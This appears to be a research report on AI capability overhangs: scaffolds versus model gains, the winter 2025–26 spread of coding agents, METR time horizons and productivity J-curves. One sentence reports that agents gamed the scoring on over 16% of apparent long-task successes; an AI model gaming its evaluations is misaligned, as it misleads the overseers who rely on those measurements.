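Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued in October 2025 that an overhang probably already existed and that people consistently underestimated it. He said that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought large returns, and that more advanced methods should bring more. He thought the overhang was shrinking in some areas as people found the easiest gains, but growing in others because most of the money and research went into scaling up models rather than using them well. Alfour concluded that safety testers would overestimate how safe a model is unless they were better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

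Several people replied that the gap had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. One argued that reinforcement learning should already have drawn out most of the easily accessible ability, at least on the kinds of tasks that developers train on. Another noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of a standard programming benchmark with only a command line, compared with 74% at its best. This critic added that METR had worked hard on its scaffolds but gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train a better model, and doubted that even the best scaffold from three years later would have changed METR's results drastically.

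For programming, later experiments support the critics. METR found no gain from Claude Code or Codex, and Liu and Han found that a year of updates to Claude Code made almost no difference on their hard tasks. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed two public leaderboards and concluded that the choice of model matters far more than that of scaffold, although the combination of the two always has some effect.

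Their position is weaker outside programming, as GPT-6 Astra's enormous gain from a better scaffold on ARC-AGI-3 shows. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that one small addition to an agent's prompt can help there too. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the addition raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups and in seven of eight comparisons on maze puzzles, though it also used more tokens. It made little difference on Terminal-Bench, which tests more familiar command-line work.

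One of the critics also conceded that the arrival of reasoning models had revealed a large overhang in further training, and that nobody knew how much of it remained. Gains from that overhang would come through a better model rather than a better scaffold.

### Messy tasks, large budgets and teams

Alfour's case is strongest for work with no clear score, since developers can't easily train a model on a task they can't grade. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop and made many poor business decisions. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding such as careful prompts and easier business tools. A participant in the debate guessed that people had put at least ten times as much work into Claude Code as into the scaffolds for such experiments. Others answered that the tasks are harder for current models, which would also explain the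 mistakes.

The critics had a useful way to limit the size of this hidden gap, which was to assume that, with enough effort, a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on scored ones. If an agent can handle 15-minute jobs in a real office and 2-hour tasks on a programming test, better elicitation could add at most three doublings, or about ten months of progress at the pace of early 2026. The actual figure is probably lower, because some of the difference comes from the office work being harder. But the method assumes that elicitation on the scored tasks is close to complete.

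*ReCreate* (2026) tried to measure that remaining gap on software problems. One model solved 184 different problems across five scaffolds, but only 147 with the best single scaffold. *ReCreate* treats the 37-problem difference as ability that a better scaffold could recover. But five attempts will nearly always solve more different problems than one, even with the same scaffold. A fair test would compare the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one.

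Scaffolds still change results considerably on open-ended research. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) had agents work out how to choose training data for other models. Optional advice often changed what the agents wrote about more than what they did, while mandatory research procedures changed which experiments they ran and made the results much better or much worse, depending on the procedure. A good procedure could therefore still improve results a lot, but it is harder to find than a good coding scaffold because each trial takes longer to judge.

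Very large computing budgets are another possible source of hidden ability. One critic of Alfour guessed that spending as much on computing as a person would earn for the same work, or much more, might give results that cheaper models would reach 6 to 12 months later. Another participant objected that nobody had shown the lead to be limited to that. Even if the lead is longer, most users wouldn't experience a jump, because by the time they could afford to spend that much, newer models would probably do the same work at an ordinary price. A government or a very rich company could have the ability early.

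Some of this spending goes on teams of agents. In *GVS5H* (2026), a model acts as a manager that plans a programming task and sends parts of it to copies of itself. Every model tested with a manager became more accurate, at about three times the cost on average. GPT-5.6 Luna with a manager matched a single answer from the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra at less than half the price. But a single answer is a weak baseline, and an ordinary agent loop might have produced much of the same gain.

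Teams are also the best reason to think the gap could grow as models improve, because weak models supervise poorly. *Harness-Zero* compared ordinary scaffold code with a scaffold in which the model also reviews its own steps. For the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, optimised code raised success on the chemistry task from 16% to 48%. Unguided review by the same model lowered it to 12%, and guided review reached only 36%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, guided review reached 57% and optimised code 58%. As models improve, scaffolds that depend on the model's judgement should therefore become more useful than they are now, and those that replace it with fixed code less useful.

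Models may also learn to write the scaffolds they need. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that AI-written scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini above plain GPT-5.4 in many cases on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. Results are less encouraging on unfamiliar problems. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports a study in which models rewrote their scaffolds for some of the ARC-AGI-3 games. On games they had not practised, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4.

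Gundlach and colleagues say future models might design their own tools as they work, which would make advanced scaffolds unnecessary. They think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more important, but their data cover too short a period to show a trend. If models do become good at designing their own tools, they could remove many small overhangs soon after each release, before a large one builds up.

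### Models and scaffolds that arrive together

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic tunes Claude and Claude Code to each other. If a developer does this, outsiders can't easily copy the result, because they can't see inside the model or afford to train a comparable one. Gundlach and colleagues add that other companies' scaffolds might even work less well with each new model. Their argument is about competition between firms, but joint tuning would also change the timing of jumps in deployed capability.

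Suppose a model and its scaffold both support 4-hour tasks, and the developer has a new version of each that supports 16-hour tasks. If deployed capability is limited by the weaker of the two, neither new version raises it alone, but releasing them together doubles it twice in one day. Outsiders see no overhang before that day because the company holds both the new model and the new scaffold. The jump comes at the model's release, rather than months later as it might have with a late scaffold.

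Such jumps do not have to be large. At the pace of early 2026, a developer that releases a new package every three or four months would add about one doubling with each release. Only a long gap between releases, or a new function that took several generations of models to get right, would produce a much larger jump.

The evidence for joint tuning is mixed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a training system that runs reinforcement learning through existing scaffolds. One model gained 0.6 points from training in its own developer's scaffold, Qwen Code, and 22.6 points from training in Codex, presumably because it was already used to Qwen Code and had to learn how to work in Codex. This suggests that familiarity matters a great deal, but that a model can acquire it later if someone can train it further. *Harnesses pay where models vary* recounts how the Chinese company Z.ai describes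 improving a model for legal work and its scaffold together, though this is the company's account of its own method.

Leading models don't seem to depend much on having a scaffold fitted to them. Arjmandi found no average advantage for Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds with their own models, and the scaffold in *Freehand* beat the developers' scaffolds without any joint training. A developer may still gain from pairing its model with its own scaffold on particular kinds of work, but the gain would have to be large to move most of a capability jump to the release date.

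Some developers train their models with many different tools and formats so that they will work in other companies' software. DeepSeek did this with its V4.1-Flash model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports steady results across eight set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex. Liu and Han still found a 14-point difference between two scaffolds with this model on their hard tasks. DeepSeek can't control which scaffold people use with a model they can download, so a better scaffold for a model like this one can still arrive separately, long after the release.

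## The spread of coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Around Christmas 2025, many software engineers decided that coding agents had started to work. If a late scaffold has ever caused a jump in deployed capability, this is a likely example, because the change seemed to take only weeks and coding software had improved a great deal that year. But models had also improved, and the main scaffolds had been available for months.

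### What arrived when

In 2023 and 2024, products such as Cursor kept the programmer in control of each step, because agents that worked alone failed too often. Devin, which worked alone, succeeded at only about 15% of its tasks in a test that Answer.AI published in January 2025. McAteer regards Claude Code, released a month later, as the first coding agent built for models that no longer needed a programmer to control each step. It let the model run commands and change files under permission rules, so a person no longer had to approve every change. Its developers designed it for the abilities they expected the next model to have.

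| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the code of its own agent, Codex |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, and engineers notice a change around Christmas |
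| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |

Three companies released stronger models within a few weeks of each other, when Claude Code was nine months old and Codex was seven months old. Both scaffolds had received many updates after launch, and these updates are the part that could count as late scaffolding.

### Rival explanations

McAteer thinks the change is better explained by models crossing a threshold of ability while scaffolds matured than by people having free time over the holidays. Alternatively, models may have improved unusually fast without crossing a threshold. Kaiser found the cause hard to identify because several of these things changed at once that winter.

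These explanations have different implications. If models suddenly improved, scores on a test that keeps the scaffold nearly fixed should jump above their trend around December. If better scaffolds were the cause, results in actual use should jump while scores on that test stay on trend. A reliability threshold would produce the same pattern, so distinguishing it from better scaffolds requires running the new model in the old scaffold. If the holidays were the only cause, people who already used agents every day should have noticed no change.

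### Time horizons before and after Christmas

METR's time horizons are the closest thing to a test with a fixed scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, but it found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simpler scaffolds, so the trend in time horizons mostly reflects changes in the models.

In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk given shortly before the spread of coding agents, Becker (2025) described the trend in time horizons as steadier than METR had expected. The horizon was about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for o1-preview, both released in 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR currently estimates that the horizon doubles every 129 days for models since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days.

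The personal blog *AGI Progress Journal* recorded METR's first estimates of the winter models' time horizons, which were 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. That increase of 1.1 doublings took eight weeks. At the trend rate it would have taken 21 weeks, so Opus 4.6 arrived about three months early. GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, did no better than GPT-5.2. METR later corrected an error in its method, which lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

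The jump is larger when measured against the slower trend of 2019 to 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from March 2026, extends that trend to a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Counting back at one doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours for early February, so Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was roughly half a year ahead of the trend. The forecaster had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 had already reached half of that in February.

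The same trend gives 5 to 6 hours for mid-December, so GPT-5.2 was close to the trend for a leading model. The first model clearly above the trend came out six weeks after Christmas, after engineers had noticed the change.

Half a year is also within the range of possible error. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only guessed how long a person would take. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours because the agents had gamed the scoring. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

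Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is also not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easy range before the winter, so the ease of progress there can't explain Opus 4.6's high score.

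Models had begun to improve faster more than a year earlier. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates a 90% acceleration in the group's index of general ability to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A faster trend would have made agents useful sooner, but it doesn't explain why the change came in December.

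Anthropic's models did not start improving faster in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in a later entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also found that the rate had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and judged that AI's help with research was probably the main cause. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic began large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI. Either way, the models themselves improved faster, and engineers who used Claude Code would have noticed at about the time coding agents spread.

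### How steady progress can feel sudden

If errors are independent and nothing catches them, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Reducing the error rate per step from 5% to 1% is therefore enough to make an agent succeed at a job it usually failed.

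Even so, raising an agent's reliability from 95% to 99% per step would take about ten months if the length of job it can handle doubles every 129 days. The improvement would lengthen the job it has an even chance of finishing from about 14 steps to about 69, a fivefold rise.

The time people spend on checking can make the change more abrupt. Suppose a job takes an engineer two hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the engineer does the job by hand after all. The average time per job, in minutes, is then

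time = 60 + 120 × (1 − chance of success)

| Errors per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Engineer's average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 165 minutes |
| 5% | 36% | 137 minutes |
| 2.5% | 60% | 108 minutes |
| 1.25% | 78% | 87 minutes |
| 0.63% | 88% | 74 minutes |
| 0.31% | 94% | 67 minutes |

An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps wastes the engineer's time. One that makes half as many is slightly better than no agent, and the next few improvements save less and less. But at some point the engineer may trust the agent enough to stop checking closely. If instructing and checking then take 10 minutes instead of 60, the average time in the last row falls from 67 minutes to 17, with no further improvement in the agent. (This ignores the cost of any errors that the engineer now misses.)

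Becker suggests that developers may need results to be correct 95% to 99% of the time before they accept them with little checking. He offers this as a possible explanation for why experienced developers in an early 2025 METR experiment took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, much as in the upper rows of the table. The 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

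The calculation simplifies real work. Agents don't fail at random, since GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. Engineers also do many kinds of work that become worth delegating at different times, which makes the overall change more gradual. A scaffold that catches errors can push an agent past the threshold, just as a better model can. A threshold helps explain why the change felt abrupt, but it doesn't show whether models or scaffolds caused it.

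### What engineers got done

Engineers' impressions are weak evidence here. The developers in METR's experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Records of finished work are more reliable, though they also have problems.

Epoch AI studied the work of 41 core contributors to the public repository in which OpenAI develops Codex. Contributors submit their code in batches called pull requests. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to produce each accepted pull request. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each person's working day.

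| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (from mid-April) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (to mid-June) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Output was flat in the second half of 2025. Then the share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of work rose fivefold in one quarter, far more than chance would explain. This rise is the best sign of a real jump in use. It also counts against the holiday explanation, because people who build Codex would not have needed time off to discover it.

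However, the share of extreme days exaggerates the change in typical days. If daily output follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the shares in the table imply that a typical day's output rose from about 3.8 hours' worth of work to 5.0, and then to 6.3 in the following quarter. An increase of about a third is large for three months, but it is much smaller than the fivefold increase in the share of extreme days, and nearly the same increase in typical output followed in the spring.

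The hours are also an upper limit on the time that AI saved, because without AI the team would have written less code or written it differently. For the median pull request, the highest of the three AI judges' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Quarterly figures also can't show whether output rose in early January or only after GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February.

In January 2026, METR collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical employees. An AI judge estimated how long the successful work would have taken without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time each person had spent with the agent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

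METR believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The judge's estimates typically differed from human ones by a factor of two or three, and were usually higher. People also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped, which made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a sample of eight pull requests. The method also covers only time spent using Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours is 2.5 times as productive over the whole day.

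One month of records shows how much the gain varied among colleagues using the same product, though it can't show a jump. The person with the largest savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Some of the difference in savings may come from the choice of tasks. Still, engineers who learned that winter to run several agents in parallel may have gained a lot without any change in the model or the scaffold.

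Figures from the companies are harder to use. McAteer reports that Claude Code reached roughly $1 billion in annual revenue within six months, which means many people were paying for it before Christmas. In July, METR (2026) cited an eightfold increase in the lines of code that Anthropic's staff merged when using its model Claude Mythos Preview, but staff estimated that their own productivity had risen only about fourfold. METR advises great caution with both kinds of figure.

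### Freelance work outside programming

If agents had improved generally at Christmas, they should also have become better at computer work other than coding. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

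The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists the scores that followed. GPT-5.2, from December, also scored 2.5%, the agent Manus 1.6 Max scored 2.9%, and Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold. In the next round of tests, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5, from June, scored 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

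The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rose steadily over the whole year. Dated by each model's release, they grew by about 31% a month from October to June and about 30% a month from June to November. In percentage points, the same results look like a slow start followed by a sharp rise, but a score that starts near zero and can't exceed 100% is easier to judge by its odds.

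Progress was less even in between. The odds rose by about 18% a month up to Opus 4.6 in February, then by about 43% a month until June. These rates are rough because the early scores depend on very few projects (4.2% is only 10 out of 240). But there is no sign in them that the winter was special, since improvement for freelance work as a whole was faster in the spring.

The index doesn't hold the scaffold fixed, either. To test GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety put each model in its developer's coding scaffold, added a tool for using graphical programs, and had a second agent criticise the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. This presumably raised all three scores, but it can't explain why Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in nearly the same setup. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost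 more.

The researchers also tried an AI judge, which they had adjusted to match human judges on earlier models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges. That implied a roughly sixfold jump from the earlier models' average of about 3%, when the real increase was about twofold.

Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. The 20-step calculation therefore fits programming better than freelance work in general, where an agent may fail because it lacks one skill, such as transcribing music.

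### When the models themselves speed up

Models can also break from their trend without a scaffold. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means that the effective number of continuations the model was choosing between shrank by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 14% a year afterwards.

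The break came too late to explain what engineers noticed at Christmas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress up to December must therefore have come almost entirely from training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how much such training can add by comparing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

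The reason the loss began to fall faster is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If gw is right, the faster fall was a jump from a late complement, a working method of pretraining. It would also be largely a return to the earlier path, which AI Impacts' formula doesn't count as a jump.

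The break may also matter less in practice than a factor of seven suggests. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents Anthropic's falling loss curve but stresses that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability showed no break when OpenAI's loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured loss, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

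### How much of the change scaffolding explains

The spread of coding agents that winter seems to owe more to models becoming good enough for existing scaffolds than to a scaffold arriving late. Claude Code and Codex were already in use when the new models came out, so existing users got each improvement immediately. Time horizons were close to their trend in December and somewhat above it in February. A steady rise like this could have made many programming jobs worth delegating.

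Liu and Han ran the closest thing to a test of the new models in the old software. They found that Opus 5, a later model, performed almost as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in a newer one. This suggests that the scaffolds of 2025 were already good enough for much stronger models, although success on set tasks doesn't measure how easy an agent is to direct or to run in parallel.

Some people closest to the models still expected scaffolding to add a lot. In a survey by Anthropic that METR cites, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026), ezyang argued that a senior engineer's judgement depends on knowledge gained from colleagues and past projects, and expected the nature of progress to change once agents needed more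 of this knowledge than a scaffold could supply. If someone finds a way to supply it, that could be the kind of late complement that was missing that winter.

For programming tasks that agents do alone, scaffold updates that autumn and winter probably explain a small part of the change, and possibly almost none. They may explain more of the gain for engineers who supervise several agents, but nobody has measured that gain well. Scaffolding mattered most to people who first adopted a good scaffold that winter. An engineer who switched from a chat window to Claude Code at Christmas may have seen a gain similar to Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench, though others had been using Claude Code since February.

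## How quickly organisations change to use new tools

An engineer can install a coding agent in a few minutes, but their employer takes much longer to change how it reviews code, plans projects and hires people. Until it does, a program that the agent writes in an hour may wait a week for approval, and the firm gets only a small part of the agent's potential benefit. Computers are the best guide to how long such changes take because, like AI models, they improved quickly and got cheaper every year, and their software was easy to copy.

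### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour of work had grown only about half as fast since 1973 as in the 25 years before. This became known as the *productivity paradox*. Growth recovered in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about ten years. When Paul David explained the delay by comparing computers with electric motors in 1990, nobody yet knew whether it would end.

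Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein offered a more specific explanation in 1996. A computer maker invents the machine, but each buyer then has to invent a way of using it, with its own programs, jobs and procedures. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this *co-invention* and studied it among large computer users that could replace a mainframe with a network of smaller, cheaper machines. Users with simple needs tended to switch early. Those with complicated, custom-built systems often waited, even when they had a lot to gain, because they would have had to rebuild so much. Cheaper chips do little to reduce this work, and a firm can rarely copy all of another's solution.

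In 2002 Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that, among several hundred large American firms, computers contributed more to output in those that also let teams make their own decisions and employed more educated staff. Well-run firms may do all of these things, so the study doesn't prove that reorganisation made the computers more productive. But a 2003 study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt also suggests that it does. Over a single year, a firm's computers raised its output by roughly what they cost. Over five to seven years the benefit was up to five times as large, presumably because the firm had been changing how it worked in the meantime.

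If agents follow this pattern, even a single large firm's gains will build up over several years rather than jump, as one department after another works out what to do with the software.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work is a kind of investment, but accounts rarely record it as one. A machine that a firm's staff build for its own use counts as output, but if the firm pays them to redesign the sales department, their wages are recorded as a cost with no matching output.

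Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out in 2021 how this distorts productivity figures. At first the figures are too low, because they leave out the new processes that workers are creating. Later they are too high, because those processes help produce goods but aren't counted as inputs. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a rough J, so they called the pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

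Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells 100 units a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them redesign the firm's processes around AI. In year 3 those ten return to production, and the new processes raise sales to 115 units.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods sold | Goods per worker | Goods and new processes per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
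| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28% in one year. The last column counts the redesign as output, valued at its cost of 10 units a year, so total output never falls and the rise in year 3 is 15%. Part of that rise is the return on the two years of redesign work. If one deducts 5 units a year for the use of the new processes, as one would for a machine, the firm has become 10% more efficient. The measured jump of 28% is therefore nearly three times the real gain.

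Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, once they counted the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. A late surge in official productivity would therefore be weak evidence that AI had suddenly become more useful, because much of the work behind the surge would have happened years earlier.

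### Early losses from AI in American factories

Brynjolfsson later joined McElheran, Yang and others to look for a J-curve inside individual factories. Their 2025 paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that productivity was at first lower in plants that used more AI. They concluded that the loss was real and not just a result of gaps in the accounts.

The team helped the US Census Bureau write questions about AI for a mandatory 2021 survey, which plant managers typically fill in. The managers reported whether they used AI in six areas, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they had particular technologies, such as software that recognises defects in photographs. The team combined the answers into an index and linked it to each plant's production records. They also used a second dataset, which followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

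These results predate ChatGPT, so they concern AI that predicts and recognises things, not agents. About 23% of plants used AI in 2021, mostly lightly. When managers named the obstacles, 43% mentioned cost, 28% had trouble finding a good use for AI, and only 12% mentioned a lack of expertise. Bresnahan and Greenstein's account of co-invention would predict the trouble with finding a use.

Among otherwise similar plants, those one standard deviation higher on the AI index were 1.33% less productive. This could understate the loss, because better-run plants may be quicker to adopt AI. To correct for that, McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about expertise, reasoning that a shortage of AI skills makes a plant less likely to use AI but shouldn't otherwise affect how well it makes its products. The estimated loss was then about 44%.

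The researchers do not treat 44% as typical, since it applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the skills. Even for those plants, the figure is hard to believe. Managers who have looked seriously into AI are more likely to notice that their plant lacks expertise, and they may also run better plants. That would make the plants with more AI look worse by comparison than they were. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because other methods also gave losses on average.

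Plants that adopted AI also showed physical signs of disruption, holding more half-finished goods, buying more robots and cutting staff. Older plants suffered most, and about half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked. These were mostly simple routines, such as making sure every worker knew the production targets or regularly reviewing the causes of problems. McElheran and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone who did the same job. A plant that hands its monitoring to software may stop using the whiteboard and so lose much of what its workers know.

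Among firms that survived, early adopters of AI later grew faster. At younger plants, a one-standard-deviation higher AI index was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Leaving out the firms that failed overstates the gain. The survey also didn't record when each plant started using AI, so the length of the dip in productivity after adoption is unknown.

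In a half-electrified cotton mill, the new equipment seemed to add very little. A factory half-reorganised around AI can do worse, producing less than it did before. The last missing change may then bring a large gain, because the plant recovers its losses and gets the benefits of AI at the same time. But plants make that last change at different times, so the industry as a whole would still improve gradually.

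### Why agents may spread slowly

Agents could repeat this history. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment for an economics volume on advanced AI, Bryan (2025) argues that the benefits of agents will lag behind their technical ability, "perhaps by many years". Chatbots spread so fast partly because a worker can try one without asking anyone. But the most valuable uses of agents, such as negotiating purchases or coordinating departments, depend on what Bryan calls the "architecture" of organisations and society. By this he means slow-changing things such as reputations, managers' skills, habits of communication, licensing rules and laws.

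Bryan ranks the difficulties of using an agent from easiest to hardest:

1. People must be able to explain the task to the agent.
2. The agent must actually try to do it.
3. The plan must still work once other people and other agents react to it.
4. The agent must get the information and help it needs.
5. Partners, customers and regulators must allow it to act.

Some of the obstacles to using agents in organisations are not technical. Suppose a car maker wants an agent to buy a new part. The agent has to know how the part will fit into the rest of the car, but some of the employees who could tell it may lose influence or work because of its decision, so they have reason to mislead it. The agent could draft a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, but the person who signs it couldn't read it, and it is unclear whether that person should be liable for its terms.

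Bryan also imagines a farmer in 1885, who could easily have predicted electric light in the kitchen and a motor car to drive to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, and many of those gains had not arrived thirty years later. A tractor was much less useful without suitable ploughs, adjustable wheels, local dealers and mechanics. Bigger farms then needed grain silos and railway lines to carry the harvest.

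Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate advances in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, which they expect to take decades. They think people and institutions can change only so fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

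These arguments seem strongest for work that involves more than one firm. They are weaker for programming. Bryan acknowledges that agents were already in everyday use there, and they spread rapidly only a few months after he wrote. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't need a supplier's consent. Somebody also had to manufacture and sell the tractor's complements, while an agent can write much of the software that connects it to a firm's other systems.

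One obstacle Bryan describes in advice to firms could disappear quickly. Many companies evaluate new software as if they bought all of it in large packages from outside vendors. That procedure makes little sense if agents can cheaply write a program for a single project, and one executive can change it. Laws and the habits of a whole profession take much longer to change because many people have to agree.

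### Agents that take over a whole job

If a firm can treat an agent roughly like a new hire, as Aschenbrenner expected, it can avoid much of this reorganisation. Firms already know how to give a newcomer a manager, permissions and tasks. They also know who is responsible when a junior employee makes a mistake, and how to deal with colleagues who withhold information. An agent that fits these arrangements avoids some of the difficulties Bryan describes, though customers and regulators may still refuse to deal with it.

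Putting an agent into an existing job also limits the gain. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a single electric motor gained little until they rearranged their machines, and a firm that replaces one clerk with one agent similarly saves mainly a salary. Agents can work through the night and in groups of hundreds, but using them this way means changing how everyone else works. Firms could save on wages quickly, and the larger benefits of reorganising might follow over many years.

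Whether one person can manage hundreds of agents depends on how much attention each of them needs. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, represents a job as a series of E decisions and adds up the human effort it takes:

human effort = (n + v + c + d) × E

Here n is the share of decisions that the agent can't make without being told what the person wants. The other terms are the effort per decision that people spend checking the results (v), correcting errors (c) and dividing the job into pieces (d). A job twice as long takes twice as much human effort unless all four terms are zero, in which case human effort doesn't depend on the job's length.

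In one of Liang's simulations, a much more capable agent reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but total effort still grew in proportion to the length of the job. Liang concludes that the change to full independence is sharp, with no intermediate stage. The model also implies that the best size for a human team shrinks as agents improve, because faster team members create more work to coordinate. Firms that keep their old teams would therefore miss part of the gain.

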